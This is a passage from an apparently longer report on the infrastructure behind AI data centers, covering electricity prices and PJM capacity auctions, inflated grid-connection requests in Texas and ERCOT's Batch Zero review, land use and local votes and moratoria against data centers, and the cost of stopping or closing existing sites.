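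Data centers use electricity steadily, averaging 75% to 90% of their own peak, so the plants that serve them stay in use. But they often reserve much more capacity than they use, and the utility may build enough to supply the full amount reserved. Who pays for the unused part depends on the contract and the state regulator.

When the IEA compared places, it found only a weak relationship between growth in electricity demand and changes in inflation-adjusted retail prices from 2019 to 2024. US states where demand grew faster generally didn't have bigger price rises, which fits the Berkeley laboratory's findings for states with many data centers. In the European Union, prices often rose while demand was flat or falling, so data centers can't have been the main reason there. But the comparison is crude because it doesn't adjust for fuel prices or taxes, and a statewide average can hide what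 happens near a cluster of data centers. The comparison also stops in 2024, before the steepest rise in the capacity prices that customers in the PJM region pay.

PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in a future year. The price was about $29 per megawatt per day for the year that began in June 2024, and about $270 for the following year. Prices in the next two auctions hit the regulatory cap, at about $329 and $333. PJM's independent market monitor identified forecasts of large data center loads as a key cause. The IEA lists other causes, including delays in connecting new power plants and a rule change that gave some gas plants less credit for reliability. The monitor also criticized PJM for introducing a new auction design before fully testing it.

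Utilities pass these costs on, so data centers are part of the reason households in the region are paying more. Capacity is only one part of a bill, so bills have not risen elevenfold. Households may also be paying for some data centers that nobody will build, because PJM's forecasts can include the same project more than once if its developer has applied in several places. PJM has already lowered its near-term forecast for 2026.

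Texas is also attracting many new data centers, but in March 2026 the price of electricity for future delivery in the north of the state was fairly flat through 2030. Traders apparently expected new solar, wind and battery projects to keep up with demand, and doubted that all the announced data centers would be built. Texas has no capacity auction, so an expected shortage would have raised these prices, though the traders could be wrong.

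It seems most likely that data centers raise bills where the grid is short of capacity and can lower them where it has capacity to spare. This is some evidence that AI will compete with people for energy. So far, though, households in the PJM region have lost money rather than electricity, and regulators can change how much of the cost falls on them. From January 2027, Virginia will have a separate rate class for customers that use over 25 megawatts at a steady rate, with minimum charges, long commitments and exit fees. Quebec's utility, Hydro-Québec, has proposed charging data centers above 5 megawatts about twice what large customers pay now.

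Less would need to be built if data centers could sometimes cut the power they draw from the grid. In earlier work the IEA found that existing power systems could take every data center it expects by 2035 if those sites could reduce their draw for between 0.1% and 1% of the hours in a year, or roughly 9 to 88 hours. Operators have been reluctant because electricity is a small part of their costs and leaving chips idle is expensive. Many also rent space to customers whose computing they can't see or postpone. Cheaper electricity is unlikely to change their minds, but they might well accept a few dozen hours of reduced power a year in return for connecting to the grid years sooner.

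## How much of the demand for grid connections is real

By June 2026 developers had asked for about 474 GW of new connections to the main Texas grid, more than five times its record demand. If all of those sites were built and ran at 70% of capacity, they would use about 2,900 TWh a year, six times what all the world's data centers used in 2025. Nobody expects that to happen, including the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid and publishes the count.

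ERCOT (2026) treats any single site that would draw more than 75 megawatts as a large load. Seventy-five megawatts is enough to supply 18,750 Texas homes at peak demand. The grid's record demand, set in August 2023, is 85,500 megawatts.

| Date | Large-load requests to ERCOT |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 63 GW |
| August 2025 | 188 GW |
| November 2025 | 226 GW |
| December 2025 | 239 GW |
| March 2026 | 410 GW |
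| Late May 2026 | 438 GW |
| June 2026 | 474 GW |

Latitude Media reported that large data centers accounted for about 77% of the requests in November 2025. By June 2026 the share was about 90%, according to the July edition of Vegas (2026), *ERCOT Update*, which ERCOT's chief executive presented to state senators. The rest comes mostly from cryptocurrency mines and industrial plants.

The jump in early 2026 was partly due to when ERCOT counted requests. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) mentions 137 new requests, totaling about 140 GW, that it had received by mid-March but not yet processed. These entered the total almost at once. RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) traced the jump to a batch of requests that came through one utility, Oncor. A growth rate calculated from those months would mostly reflect how quickly ERCOT processed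 requests.

### From request to operation

ERCOT sorts connection requests into five stages by how far they have progressed. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives the figures for each stage from ERCOT's monthly report for April 2026. The stages don't overlap, so the figures add up to the total.

| Stage, April 2026 | GW | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
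| Studies under ERCOT's review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Studies approved | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to switch on, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |
| Total | 445.8 | |

For most of the 321 GW, ERCOT knows little more than the megawatts, the timing and the rough location. New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW* reports that some requests don't have a confirmed grid connection point. Jeff Billo, the ERCOT vice president who presented the figures, said some requests may be speculative, while others may be stuck in a utility's backlog. The group also includes capacity that ERCOT turned down after reviewing the studies. So it would be wrong to call all 321 GW phantom demand, meaning requests for power that nobody will use.

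Still, more than 90% of the new capacity between August 2025 and April 2026 had no studies behind it. In August, a lawyer quoted by S&P Global gave the total as 188 GW, of which 82 GW was under review. By April, the total had grown by about 258 GW and the part under review by only 12 GW.

Published counts of how much is actually operating vary from under 4 GW to about 7 GW, mainly because ERCOT measures it in several ways:

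- The 5.9 GW in the table adds up the highest draw each site has ever had, even if the sites peaked in different years.
- The figure of 3.9 GW (3,883 MW) adds up each site's highest draw within one month. ERCOT published it in March 2026, though the slide gives the month as March 2025, apparently by mistake.
- The most that all the sites drew at the same moment in that month was 3.8 GW, which is what the grid actually had to supply.

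The lawyer's figure of 7 GW "connected" for August 2025 probably includes capacity that ERCOT had approved but that sites were not yet using, since approvals had reached 9 GW by March. Each count includes cryptocurrency mines and factories, so AI's share is smaller.

The tracker lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record* divides 3.9 GW by the whole queue and calculates that 0.9% of it has gone "from request to reality". That makes the requests look worse than they are, because most are less than a year and a half old and a data center takes one or two years to build even when power is available. It would be fairer to compare today's sites with an older queue. In September 2022 the queue was 38.1 GW, by the same tracker's figures. Three and a half years later, ERCOT had approved 9 GW to switch on. Even on the generous assumption that all 9 GW was already in the 2022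 queue, only about a quarter of that queue had been approved.

### Why developers ask for more than they will use

Until this summer, a developer only had to fill in an information form to join the Texas queue, according to Cobler (2026), in *Texas grid regulator to consider new rules for data centers*. ABC13 Houston's version of the same reporting, *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026), says a process designed for 40 to 50 projects received 225 requests in 2025, some from speculators. Speculators can profit without ever running a data center, because land is worth more with a power connection.

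Serious companies have reasons to file too often as well. Suppose a company wants one data center, and any given site has a 30% chance of getting power in time. If it files for $n$ sites and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1-0.3)^n$$

If each request for a grid connection has an independent 30% chance of succeeding, a company that files five has an 83% chance that at least one succeeds. Filing five makes sense for a company that needs only one connection, but the queue then shows five times its actual demand. The benefit is smaller in practice because the chances aren't independent, since one shortage of transformers can delay all five requests. Even a small benefit can justify an extra request, though, when filing it costs almost nothing.

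Nobody knows how common duplicate requests for grid connections are. Developers of power plants have to disclose a standard set of facts when they ask for a connection, but Latitude Media notes that large customers did not have to. Industry experts suspected that AI companies were filing many requests and waiting to see which came through first, but they could not count the duplicates.

The old method of review made the problem worse. Utilities studied projects one at a time, and a new project could invalidate the results for others nearby. Vegas's *ERCOT Update* of April 2026 calls this a restudy loop. Projects had no reserved capacity until they switched on, so a nearly finished application could need a new study whenever a project nearby applied. The delays made any single site riskier, so developers had more reason to apply for several, which caused more delays.

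### Making a request cost something

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025 to help establish which requests for grid connections are real. The law requires the state's utility commission to make large customers disclose whether they have similar requests elsewhere in Texas, and gave it until December 2026 to write the rules. It also covers how utilities forecast demand, who pays for transmission, and when the grid operator can cut off large sites in an emergency. A data center now needs the commission's approval to move in beside an existing power plant, because it could otherwise take the plant's output from other customers when the grid is short of power.

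In March 2026 the commission proposed that developers show control of their site and post $50,000 per megawatt early in the connection process. Most of the money would be non-refundable. A one-gigawatt site would require $50 million, which should discourage developers who have an option on land but no customer.

The security is small for a large AI company. At the IEA's estimate of $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $40–50 billion, and the security is about a tenth of one percent of that. A delay can cost more. When the governor halted new connections in August, Sonal Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, reported an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF that the halt could cost projects up to $15 billion. Spread over all 49.8 GW, that would be about $300,000 per megawatt, six times the security. A company might therefore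 consider the security worth paying if filing for a second site lets it avoid a similar delay.

Requiring developers to pay for power over many years is a stronger test of whether their demand is real. AEP Ohio, a utility that serves the Columbus area, had more than 30 GW of requests from data centers. In July 2025 the state regulator approved a tariff that makes large new data centers pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it. Requests fell to about 13 GW, without engineers having to study the projects that dropped out. Some of those projects may have been real but moved to a cheaper state or switched to their own gas turbines because of the tariff.

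### Batch Zero

ERCOT's main remedy is to study projects together, and it is the first US grid operator to review large customers this way. The utility commission approved the new process on June 18, 2026, and ERCOT calls the first group Batch Zero.

Developers submit studies and a technical model by a deadline, and ERCOT then calculates how much new demand the grid can take each year from 2028 to 2032. It divides that capacity among the projects and publishes a plan for the lines they need. Each project's share is reserved, so a later applicant can't force the project to be studied again. Projects that finished most of their studies under the old system keep the capacity from those studies, and ERCOT calls these projects base load. Other projects might get all the capacity they asked for, part of it, or none until the next batch.

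The technical model has to show how the site behaves when the voltage dips, because data centers tend to protect their computers by disconnecting from the grid. ERCOT found that four groups of large sites could together drop more than 3.2 GW in one disturbance. A grid can have trouble keeping its frequency steady when it suddenly loses that much demand.

The deadline of July 10 removed more than half of the requested capacity. The August edition of Vegas's *ERCOT Update* (2026) gives the preliminary position on July 28:

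| Preliminary status | Projects | GW |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 |
| Eligible, class not yet decided | 49 | 25 |
| Eligible to compete for capacity | 127 | 114 |
| Out: no technical model | 47 | 20 |
| Out: no qualifying study | 315 | 274 |

These groups add up to 498 GW, slightly more than the June total, probably because developers kept applying and some base-load sites are already running. About 205 GW remained eligible. Base-load projects averaged about 430 MW and those without a qualifying study averaged twice that, so developers seem to have requested more power for projects they had done less work on.

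Even 205 GW is more than twice the grid's record demand. The previous section estimated that the world's memory factories can support at most 25 GW of new AI servers a year. If all the eligible sites were AI data centers, Texas alone would need more than eight years of that output. The sites would cost over $9 trillion at $45,000 per kilowatt, about twelve times what the four largest spenders plan to spend in 2026. Developers had to complete paperwork to meet Batch Zero's first deadline, but they can do that even for a site they will never have the chips to fill.

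ERCOT also planned to ask a sample of developers for purchase orders, land agreements, construction contracts and agreements with the companies that would use the sites. Before it could classify the projects, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on August 3 on new data center connections until the state had audited the projects. He asked about ownership, public incentives, water, cooling and effects on nearby communities. According to his letter, quoted in the law firm Gibson Dunn's briefing *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT*, any project that violates the requirements "must be denied connection to the Texas grid."

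ERCOT missed its August 7 deadline for classifying projects, and the commission allowed it to continue on a later schedule. ERCOT could collect information from more than 400 large and medium-sized electricity users (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December*). The report on the governor's audit is due on December 10, 2026 (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). On September 3, ERCOT told utilities which of their projects were provisionally included, in its *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026). It attached conditions and gave no total in gigawatts. ERCOT was still revising its verification questions in mid-October.

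Batch Zero has therefore shortened the queue but has not yet allocated any capacity. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Interconnection Study Scope* (2026), written before the pause, called for results by April 9, 2027. Developers would then have to post security and prove control of their sites by about June, and a final transmission plan would follow in the fall. If the June date holds, the number of developers that drop out then should measure phantom demand much better than anything published so far.

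Developers can also improve their chances by needing less from the grid. A site with its own generation needs less transmission capacity, and one that lets ERCOT reduce its draw when local lines are full can connect before all the new lines are built. Providing generation is still optional in Texas, unlike in Ireland.

### Virginia and the federal rules

Texas seems to be an extreme case. In Virginia, Dominion's data center contracts, described in the first section, came to about 12 times the peak demand of the data centers already running, while the Texas total is about 75 times the most that large sites there have ever drawn. Both places attract the same companies, but Dominion doesn't count a project until the developer has met its conditions for an engineering study. Of those conditions, the $250,000 deposit is trivial for a data center, so the paperwork and the need to hold land probably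 deter more developers than the deposit does.

Utilities can't easily see duplicate requests filed in other states. Senate Bill 6 requires companies to disclose similar requests within Texas, but a company that files in Texas, Virginia and Ohio may still be counted three times in national totals. Only a federal rule could easily fix that, and federal authority over large loads is limited and contested. FERC does not oversee connection rules for the main Texas grid, and its October 2026 ruling against PJM's plan rested partly on the states' jurisdiction. PJM's newer proposal for joint reviews resembles the Texas method. For now, the cost of entering a queue differs by state, and the cheapest queues are likely to attract the weakest projects.

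### What a queue can measure

A request becomes an allocation only when a utility or grid operator commits capacity to it. By that standard, Texas had allocated about 9 GW outright by the spring of 2026, plus some part of the 22 GW with approved studies. Requests also grew much faster than connected capacity. They rose from 63 to 226 GW in about eleven months, doubling about every six months. By the lawyer's figures, connected capacity was growing about 30% a year in August 2025, and at that rate it would double in a little over two and a half years.

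Signed contracts fall in between. American Electric Power, which owns a Texas utility as well as the one in Ohio, reported 41 GW of contracts in Texas through 2030 that meet Senate Bill 6's conditions, 88% of them with data centers or cryptocurrency miners. This one utility's customers have contracted for power equal to almost half of the state's record demand, and more than ERCOT had approved in the whole state. Some of them have therefore signed for power that the grid may not be able to deliver on time. The company says the timing depends on what resources are available.

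A queue can also miss real demand, because sites that run entirely on their own gas turbines or stay below 75 megawatts don't need to join it. The Texas total is good evidence that many people expect electricity for AI to be valuable, but it doesn't reliably indicate how much AI will use. Billo told ERCOT's board in the spring that the total was becoming less relevant and that ERCOT expected to report different figures.

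### Real money for phantom demand

Phantom demand matters because power lines take years to build, so planners have to commit before they know which customers will connect. Recent forecasts implied that Texas would have to more than quadruple its energy production within six years, ABC13 Houston reported, but ERCOT says those forecasts are wrong. In May ERCOT decided not to publish its usual report on future power reserves because it couldn't tell which large sites to count, according to Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026).

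Some money is already being spent. Transmission projects planned or under construction in ERCOT's area came to about $32.6 billion in February 2026, though much of that has nothing to do with AI. Oilfields in West Texas alone have needed a great deal of new line. Developers are also proposing more gas plants. The gas capacity waiting to connect rose from 61 GW in February to 78 GW in June, and several of the plants are tied to large sites next door. These plants may be speculative too. Texas set up a fund of loans and grants for new gas plants in 2023, and by November 2025 developers had withdrawn at least eight projects, about 35% of the capacity first proposed.

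The effect on other customers depends on how many of the expected sites arrive. In the previous section's notation, a utility with fixed costs $F$ and sales $E$ spends an extra $\Delta F$ to serve new sites that should buy $\Delta E$. If only a fraction $r$ of that demand appears, and fuel costs per unit stay the same, the average price falls only when

$$r > \frac{\Delta F/\Delta E}{F/E}$$

Suppose the new lines and plants cost 80% as much per unit of expected sales as the existing ones. Everyone's price falls slightly if all the expected data centers arrive, but it rises if only half do, and households then help pay for unused capacity. A tariff like AEP Ohio's protects households by collecting most of the expected revenue from a developer even if its data center doesn't arrive, as long as the developer signed before the utility built and is still solvent when payment is due.

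The Texas commission has also changed what planners may count. ERCOT considered discounting requests according to the share of earlier projects that had switched on, but chose instead to rely on projects that qualify for Batch Zero. After 2026, a large site will enter the Texas forecast only if its developer has signed a connection agreement that meets the new rules. This should keep most phantom demand out of the plans, but it could also leave real customers waiting for power. A data center can be built in a year or two, so it may be ready well before its power supply if planners wait for a signed agreement before starting on the lines.

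## Who grants land for data centers, and who refuses

Every data center developer needs land, even one that uses its own gas turbines instead of a grid connection. In the United States, local officials usually decide what a company may build, but in 2026 voters in dozens of towns made that decision themselves. This gave them a more direct say over land than the public has over chips or electricity.

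### How much land AI takes

OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres and has a planned capacity of about 1.2 GW, or roughly 730 acres per gigawatt. S&P Global (2026) reports that a developer wanted 2,100 acres near the Manassas battlefield in Virginia but dropped the plan in July. The site in Box Elder County, Utah, covers 40,000 acres for 9 GW, or about 4,400 acres per gigawatt, though much of that land will presumably hold power plants or stay empty.

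Even so, AI needs little of the country's land. Fortune (2026) reported that the data centers in the US pipeline at the end of 2025 would require 241 GW. At Abilene's density, they would take about 176,000 acres, or 0.02% of the roughly 880 million acres in American farms. At the Utah site's density, they would take about 0.12%.

Generating a data center's power can take far more land than its buildings do. A solar farm needs roughly six acres per megawatt of capacity and produces about a quarter of that capacity on average. A one-gigawatt data center running at 70% of capacity would need around 17,000 acres of panels. Solar farms for all 241 GW would still cover less than half a percent of US farmland, so solar panels for data centers are a long way from replacing food crops.

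Land is scarcer where data centers cluster. Loudoun County, at the center of the northern Virginia market, covers about 330,000 acres. Dominion's data center customers drew 4 GW at their peak in 2025. If all of them were in Loudoun and built at Abilene's density, they would fill about 1% of the county, or nearly 4% at the 16.6 GW that Dominion forecasts for 2046. But a developer can't use most of a county, because the land already has buildings on it or is too far from a substation.

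Data center companies can also pay more for land than almost anyone else. The Abilene data center is estimated to cost $32 billion, or about $37 million an acre. Even a land price of $1 million an acre, which few farmers or homebuilders could match, would add less than 3% to that.

Satellite images show how fast companies are building on these sites. The IEA tracked 21 large AI-focused data centers in the United States, each with a planned capacity of between 600 MW and 5 GW, and estimated their installed capacity from the floor space completed. Floor space tripled in 18 months, and estimated capacity tripled with it to more than 6 GW, doubling about every 11 months. Because the estimate is based on finished buildings, some of that capacity may still lack chips or power.

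Nineteen of the 21 AI data centers are within 65 kilometers of the center of a city with at least 100,000 people, even though companies have more freedom in where they put AI data centers than ordinary ones and could choose remote places. Many will eventually use far more electricity than the city next to them. Enough people live near them for their construction to become a local political issue.

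### How a site gets its land

Negotiations often begin well before the public hears of them. Michigan Public's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026) reports that Susan Bourgeois got her first data center pitch 15 minutes after her appointment as head of Louisiana's economic development agency, when the chief executive of the utility Entergy Louisiana took her aside in a hotel lobby. Companies comparing sites commonly ask officials to sign confidentiality agreements so that landowners don't raise their prices and rivals don't learn of the plan. The agreements also keep residents from finding out which company is coming, sometimes until shortly before the vote.

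Most large sites need rezoning because the cheapest big parcels are farmland or woodland. Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned four parcels from rural residential to light industrial for a $6 billion data center. In its April *Briefing 04/10/2026*, Data Center Watch (2026), a project that tracks local opposition, lists a vote in Coweta County, Georgia, to turn an 800-acre forest into a $17 billion campus.

Sometimes the local government owns the land. Ballotpedia (2026), an encyclopedia of US elections, describes a proposal to put 11 data center buildings with a capacity of 800 MW on the city-owned site of a former General Motors plant in Janesville, Wisconsin.

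Local governments often offer tax breaks as well as land. Some waive part of the property tax or the sales tax on equipment. Others set up a tax incremental district, which uses the extra property tax from a development to pay for the roads and pipes that serve it. Schools and other services receive none of that extra tax until those costs are paid off.

The federal government has begun to offer land too. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for AI data centers, at Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. Local zoning may limit construction much less on federal land, so nearby residents could have less power to refuse.

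### From application to ballot

A developer usually buys an option on the land and then applies to have it rezoned. Planning staff review the application, a planning commission holds a hearing, and the council or county board votes. In many places, opponents can then collect signatures to put the decision to a referendum.

Frederick County, Maryland, rezoned 838 acres for data centers and created a 2,615-acre zone for them near Adamstown, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Opponents needed 15,611 valid signatures by March 20, 2026, to force a public vote. They submitted 24,053 the day before the deadline, and the Board of Elections accepted 21,029 of them in April. The county council then had to choose between putting the question on the general election ballot and holding a special election.

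It takes few people to challenge a project in a small town. Opponents of the $6 billion data center in Wilmington needed 1,122 valid signatures and filed 1,529.

Many petitions fail before anyone votes. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures against a 600-acre campus because the petition forms lacked legal descriptions of the properties. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected only about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. A judge ruled that residents of Independence, Missouri, couldn't hold a referendum on tax incentives for a data center. In Mason, Michigan, residents petitioned against a data center ordinance they thought was too weak. The council repealed the ordinance instead of holding a vote, and the mayor pointed out that the council could pass it again at its next meeting.

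A vote against a data center doesn't always stop it. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion project, but construction began weeks later, according to Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026).

### What voters and councils decided in 2026

By November 4, voters across the country had decided 47 local measures on data centers, and in 46 they either backed new restrictions or rejected proposals to encourage the centers, according to Ballotpedia figures cited in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). Voters had decided only four measures by August 11 (Ballotpedia, 2026), so nearly all of the 47 were decided in the last three months.

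Voters often rejected data centers by wide margins. CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026) reports that Monterey Park, California, voted 86% to 14% to ban them, stopping at least one project that was almost ready for construction. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters across the November measures rejected data center development. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where the industry's supporters won.

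Many of the measures do less than Mahoney describes in writing that voters in the other places either banned data centers or halted every planned one. Besides bans, *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) lists temporary moratoriums, limits on energy use, requirements for a public vote before construction, and purely advisory measures. The measure that Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed in the spring with 66% of the vote requires voters' approval for tax incremental districts worth more than $10 million but doesn't ban anything.

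Opponents won in 46 of these 47 communities. That is good evidence that organized opponents nearly always win once they get a vote, but weaker evidence about towns that never held one, because the 47 aren't a random sample of the country. A council that wants a data center has little reason to ask voters about it, and more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so they reached the ballot where opponents were already organized. In 21 Ohio municipalities, residents turned to ballot measures or referendums, many drafted with help from a statewide campaign group. Most of the places that voted in November were small or rural, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Data Center Ballot Measures Pass by Wide Margins in Dozens of Communities*.

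National polling suggests that many other towns might vote the same way. Whalen reports a University of Massachusetts Amherst survey in which only 11% of Americans said they would support an AI data center in their own community. This figure probably understates support for data centers in general, because people often object to large projects nearby that they would accept elsewhere.

Most restrictions have come from councils, without a public vote. Cities and counties had adopted more than 100 moratoria by July, according to a summary by the law firm Linklaters, *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center* (2026). By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) notes that most of these pauses were meant to give officials time to write rules.

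Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on "mega data centers" on November 10, four days after Mayor Lauren McLean proposed it. She called it "pulling the emergency brake", but the city had no applications for such centers. Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend an existing pause to June 30, 2027. The pause covers applications to build or expand data centers.

In Memphis, xAI already runs large AI data centers, and Black-led environmental groups have fought them over pollution for years. An 18-month moratorium failed in the city council on a 6–6 tie, but on October 20 the council voted 7–5 for a 135-day pause on new projects. Counted from that vote, the pause would end in early March 2027. A pause that short delays new projects only slightly unless the council uses the time to pass lasting rules, which it was still discussing in November.

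### What states have done

New York has gone further than most states. On July 14 Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a pause on state environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 MW or more. The pause lasts until the state finishes studying how data centers affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities, which Hochul expects to take about a year. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) describes the pause as lasting up to one year, but the law firm Foley & Lardner points out that the order has no fixed end date.

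The pause has large gaps, as Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains. It doesn't apply to projects whose permit applications the state had accepted as complete before July 14, or to those that need only local approval. It also exempts data centers that mainly serve manufacturing, medicine, education or certain kinds of research. The order doesn't close any of the more than 130 data centers already operating in the state.

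New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill that would pause projects of 20 MW or more for a year and create separate electricity and water rates for large data centers. Supporters rallied for the bill on December 2, when it had not yet reached Governor Hochul (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*). The Rockland County Business Journal expected a veto in July, but also reported that Hochul was discussing an end to sales tax breaks and other subsidies for data centers.

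Maine almost acted first. Its legislature passed a temporary ban on data centers in the spring, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24. Washington Examiner's *Mills vetoes Maine data center ban* (2026) reports that Mills agreed a moratorium was appropriate but objected that the bill did not exempt one particular project. By July, lawmakers in 14 states besides New York had considered bills to ban or delay new data centers. S&P Global reported that six of those bills had failed and a governor had vetoed a seventh.

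Campaigners in Ohio tried to put a permanent ban on data centers above 25 MW to a statewide vote, for which they needed 413,487 signatures by July 1. Only 23 states allow citizens to start ballot measures of this kind, according to MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks state legislation.

No US state appears to have banned large data centers permanently. The biggest pause by planned capacity is probably the one in Texas, which held up 49.8 GW of projects for an audit. New York's order covers only some of the data center requests in the state's connection queue, which totaled nearly 12 GW in May. A few countries have gone further than any US state. Singapore and the Netherlands, for example, both paused new data centers nationally for a time.

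### What people object to

Electricity bills seem to be the most common complaint. Jamil Davis, who organizes voters in northern Florida, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centers came up almost every time he knocked on a door. People also object to water use, noise, pollution and the loss of farmland. The draft law in Memphis also lists vibration, lighting, traffic and the strain on emergency services. In February, residents protested in Johor, Malaysia, against data centers' water use, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

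Some opposition is about AI itself. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) mentions surveys in which people worry about AI's effects on jobs, the economy and society. In an NBC exit poll in November, 56% of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so the result doesn't show whether voters were concerned about electricity bills or about losing their jobs to AI. It also doesn't show which candidates they favored as a result.

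Companies can remove some objections to data centers much more easily than others. They can pay for grid upgrades, install quieter cooling or fund a local school. New York's order gave a state agency 60 days to write a guide to help local governments negotiate such benefits. If people mainly object to the local effects, opposition could fade as companies reduce them or compensate for them. But these measures are unlikely to change the minds of people who fear for their jobs or think AI is dangerous.

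### How much building the refusals have stopped

Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 25 data center projects in 2025, up from six in 2024, according to a count by the research service Heatmap Pro reported in Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). The 25 projects would have drawn at least 4.7 GW. Developers canceled more than 20 others in the first quarter of 2026.

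Whether 4.7 GW is a lot depends on the comparison.

| What the number counts | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| US projects canceled over local opposition, 2025 | at least 4.7 |
| Large data centers completed worldwide, 2025 | between 5 and 6 |
| US pipeline under active development, end of 2025 | about 80 |
| Growth of the US pipeline during 2025 | about 148 |
| Whole US pipeline, end of 2025 | 241 |

Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) reports that developers planned 16 GW of data centers for 2026, nearly triple what they had built in 2025. The capacity canceled in the United States was almost as large as the capacity completed worldwide. But the canceled projects would have opened over several years, so it is fairer to compare them with the whole pipeline. The cancellations came to 2% of that pipeline, or about 6% of the part under active development.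 The pipeline grew by about 31 GW for every gigawatt that opponents stopped in 2025.

Data Center Watch's counts are larger because they include delayed projects. It counted 48 projects worth $156 billion that local opposition blocked or stalled in 2025. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reports at least 75, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in those three months.

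Dollar totals are hard to convert into capacity. The Janesville proposal would cost $10,000 per kilowatt, while the IEA estimates $40,000 to $50,000 for an advanced AI data center with all its equipment. At those prices, $130 billion would pay for about 3 to 13 GW, depending largely on whether the announced costs include chips. Many of the delayed projects may still go ahead.

Local opposition is only one cause of delay. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30% to 50% of the data centers due in 2026 to open late or not at all. The firm blamed shortages of power and grid equipment as well as local opposition. A quarter of the projects hadn't disclosed how they would get electricity. Some of the projects that opponents delayed would probably have been late anyway.

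These counts also don't show how many developers built elsewhere. Many apply in several places at once, as the Texas queue suggests. Take the earlier example of a company that applies for five sites. If local opposition cut its chance of getting each site from 30% to 20%, its chance of getting at least one would fall only from 83% to 67%. So opponents could win many more local fights without reducing construction nearly as much, unless refusals became common almost everywhere. Towns that are less organized, or that need the money more, could end up with more of the data centers.

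National figures show no sign that refusals have slowed AI investment overall. The four largest spenders increased their capital expenditure by more than half between the first and third quarters of 2026, while opposition was spreading. They might have spent more without the opposition, but shortages of chips, turbines and grid connections were already limiting how fast they could build.

The refusals are better evidence about local politics. If officials can turn down a data center without suffering for it, competition is weaker than it must be for the gradual disempowerment argument to hold. So far, refusing seems to have done them little harm, and with so many voters against data centers, approving one may be the bigger political risk. But most of these towns don't yet depend on data centers for tax revenue. The abandoned project near Manassas is a harder test, because it was close to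 the world's largest data center market. Local protests and lawsuits still defeated it after years of planning.

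## What can be undone, and at what cost

A town that refuses a data center loses little more than the revenue it might have had. Undoing one that already exists costs more. How much more depends on whether people want to stop new projects, switch sites off for a time, put the buildings and equipment to other uses, or close the sites for good.

| Act | Who can order it | Who bears most of the loss |
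|---|---|---|
| Stop new projects | Company boards, lenders, councils, states, utilities and their regulators | Developers who have already bought land or equipment, builders, and towns that expected the tax revenue |
| Switch sites off for a time | The company that runs the site, or the grid operator when power is short | The company, whose chips lose value while idle, and its customers |
| Put assets to other uses | The owner, or its creditors after a bankruptcy, within the zoning rules | Shareholders and lenders, if the new use earns less |
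| Close sites for good | The owner, or a legislature | Owners and lenders, taxpayers if the state has to pay compensation, and other electricity customers |

American law makes it much cheaper for a government to stop new data centers than to close old ones. In most states, a developer who holds a permit and has done substantial construction gains a right to finish, which a later moratorium usually can't take away. The Constitution also requires governments to pay for property they take, and courts sometimes apply this to a regulation that makes property worthless.

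Grid operators can already switch sites off in an emergency, and Senate Bill 6 extended that power in Texas. Irish operators can also reduce the power a new data center may draw if its own generators supply less than it promised, according to *CRU Publishes Long Awaited Final Policy on Data Centre Connections*, a briefing by the law firm William Fry. Regulators wrote these rules to protect the electricity supply, but they would also work for stopping an AI system at any site that depends on the grid.

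### What Alphabet has already promised

A board can stop approving new projects at any meeting, but the company still has obligations under the contracts it has signed. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments (contracts to buy equipment, capacity or energy in future years), more than four times its planned capital expenditure for 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, takes the figure from Alphabet's quarterly filing and notes that it covers chips, servers, electricity and video rights, so not all of it is for AI.

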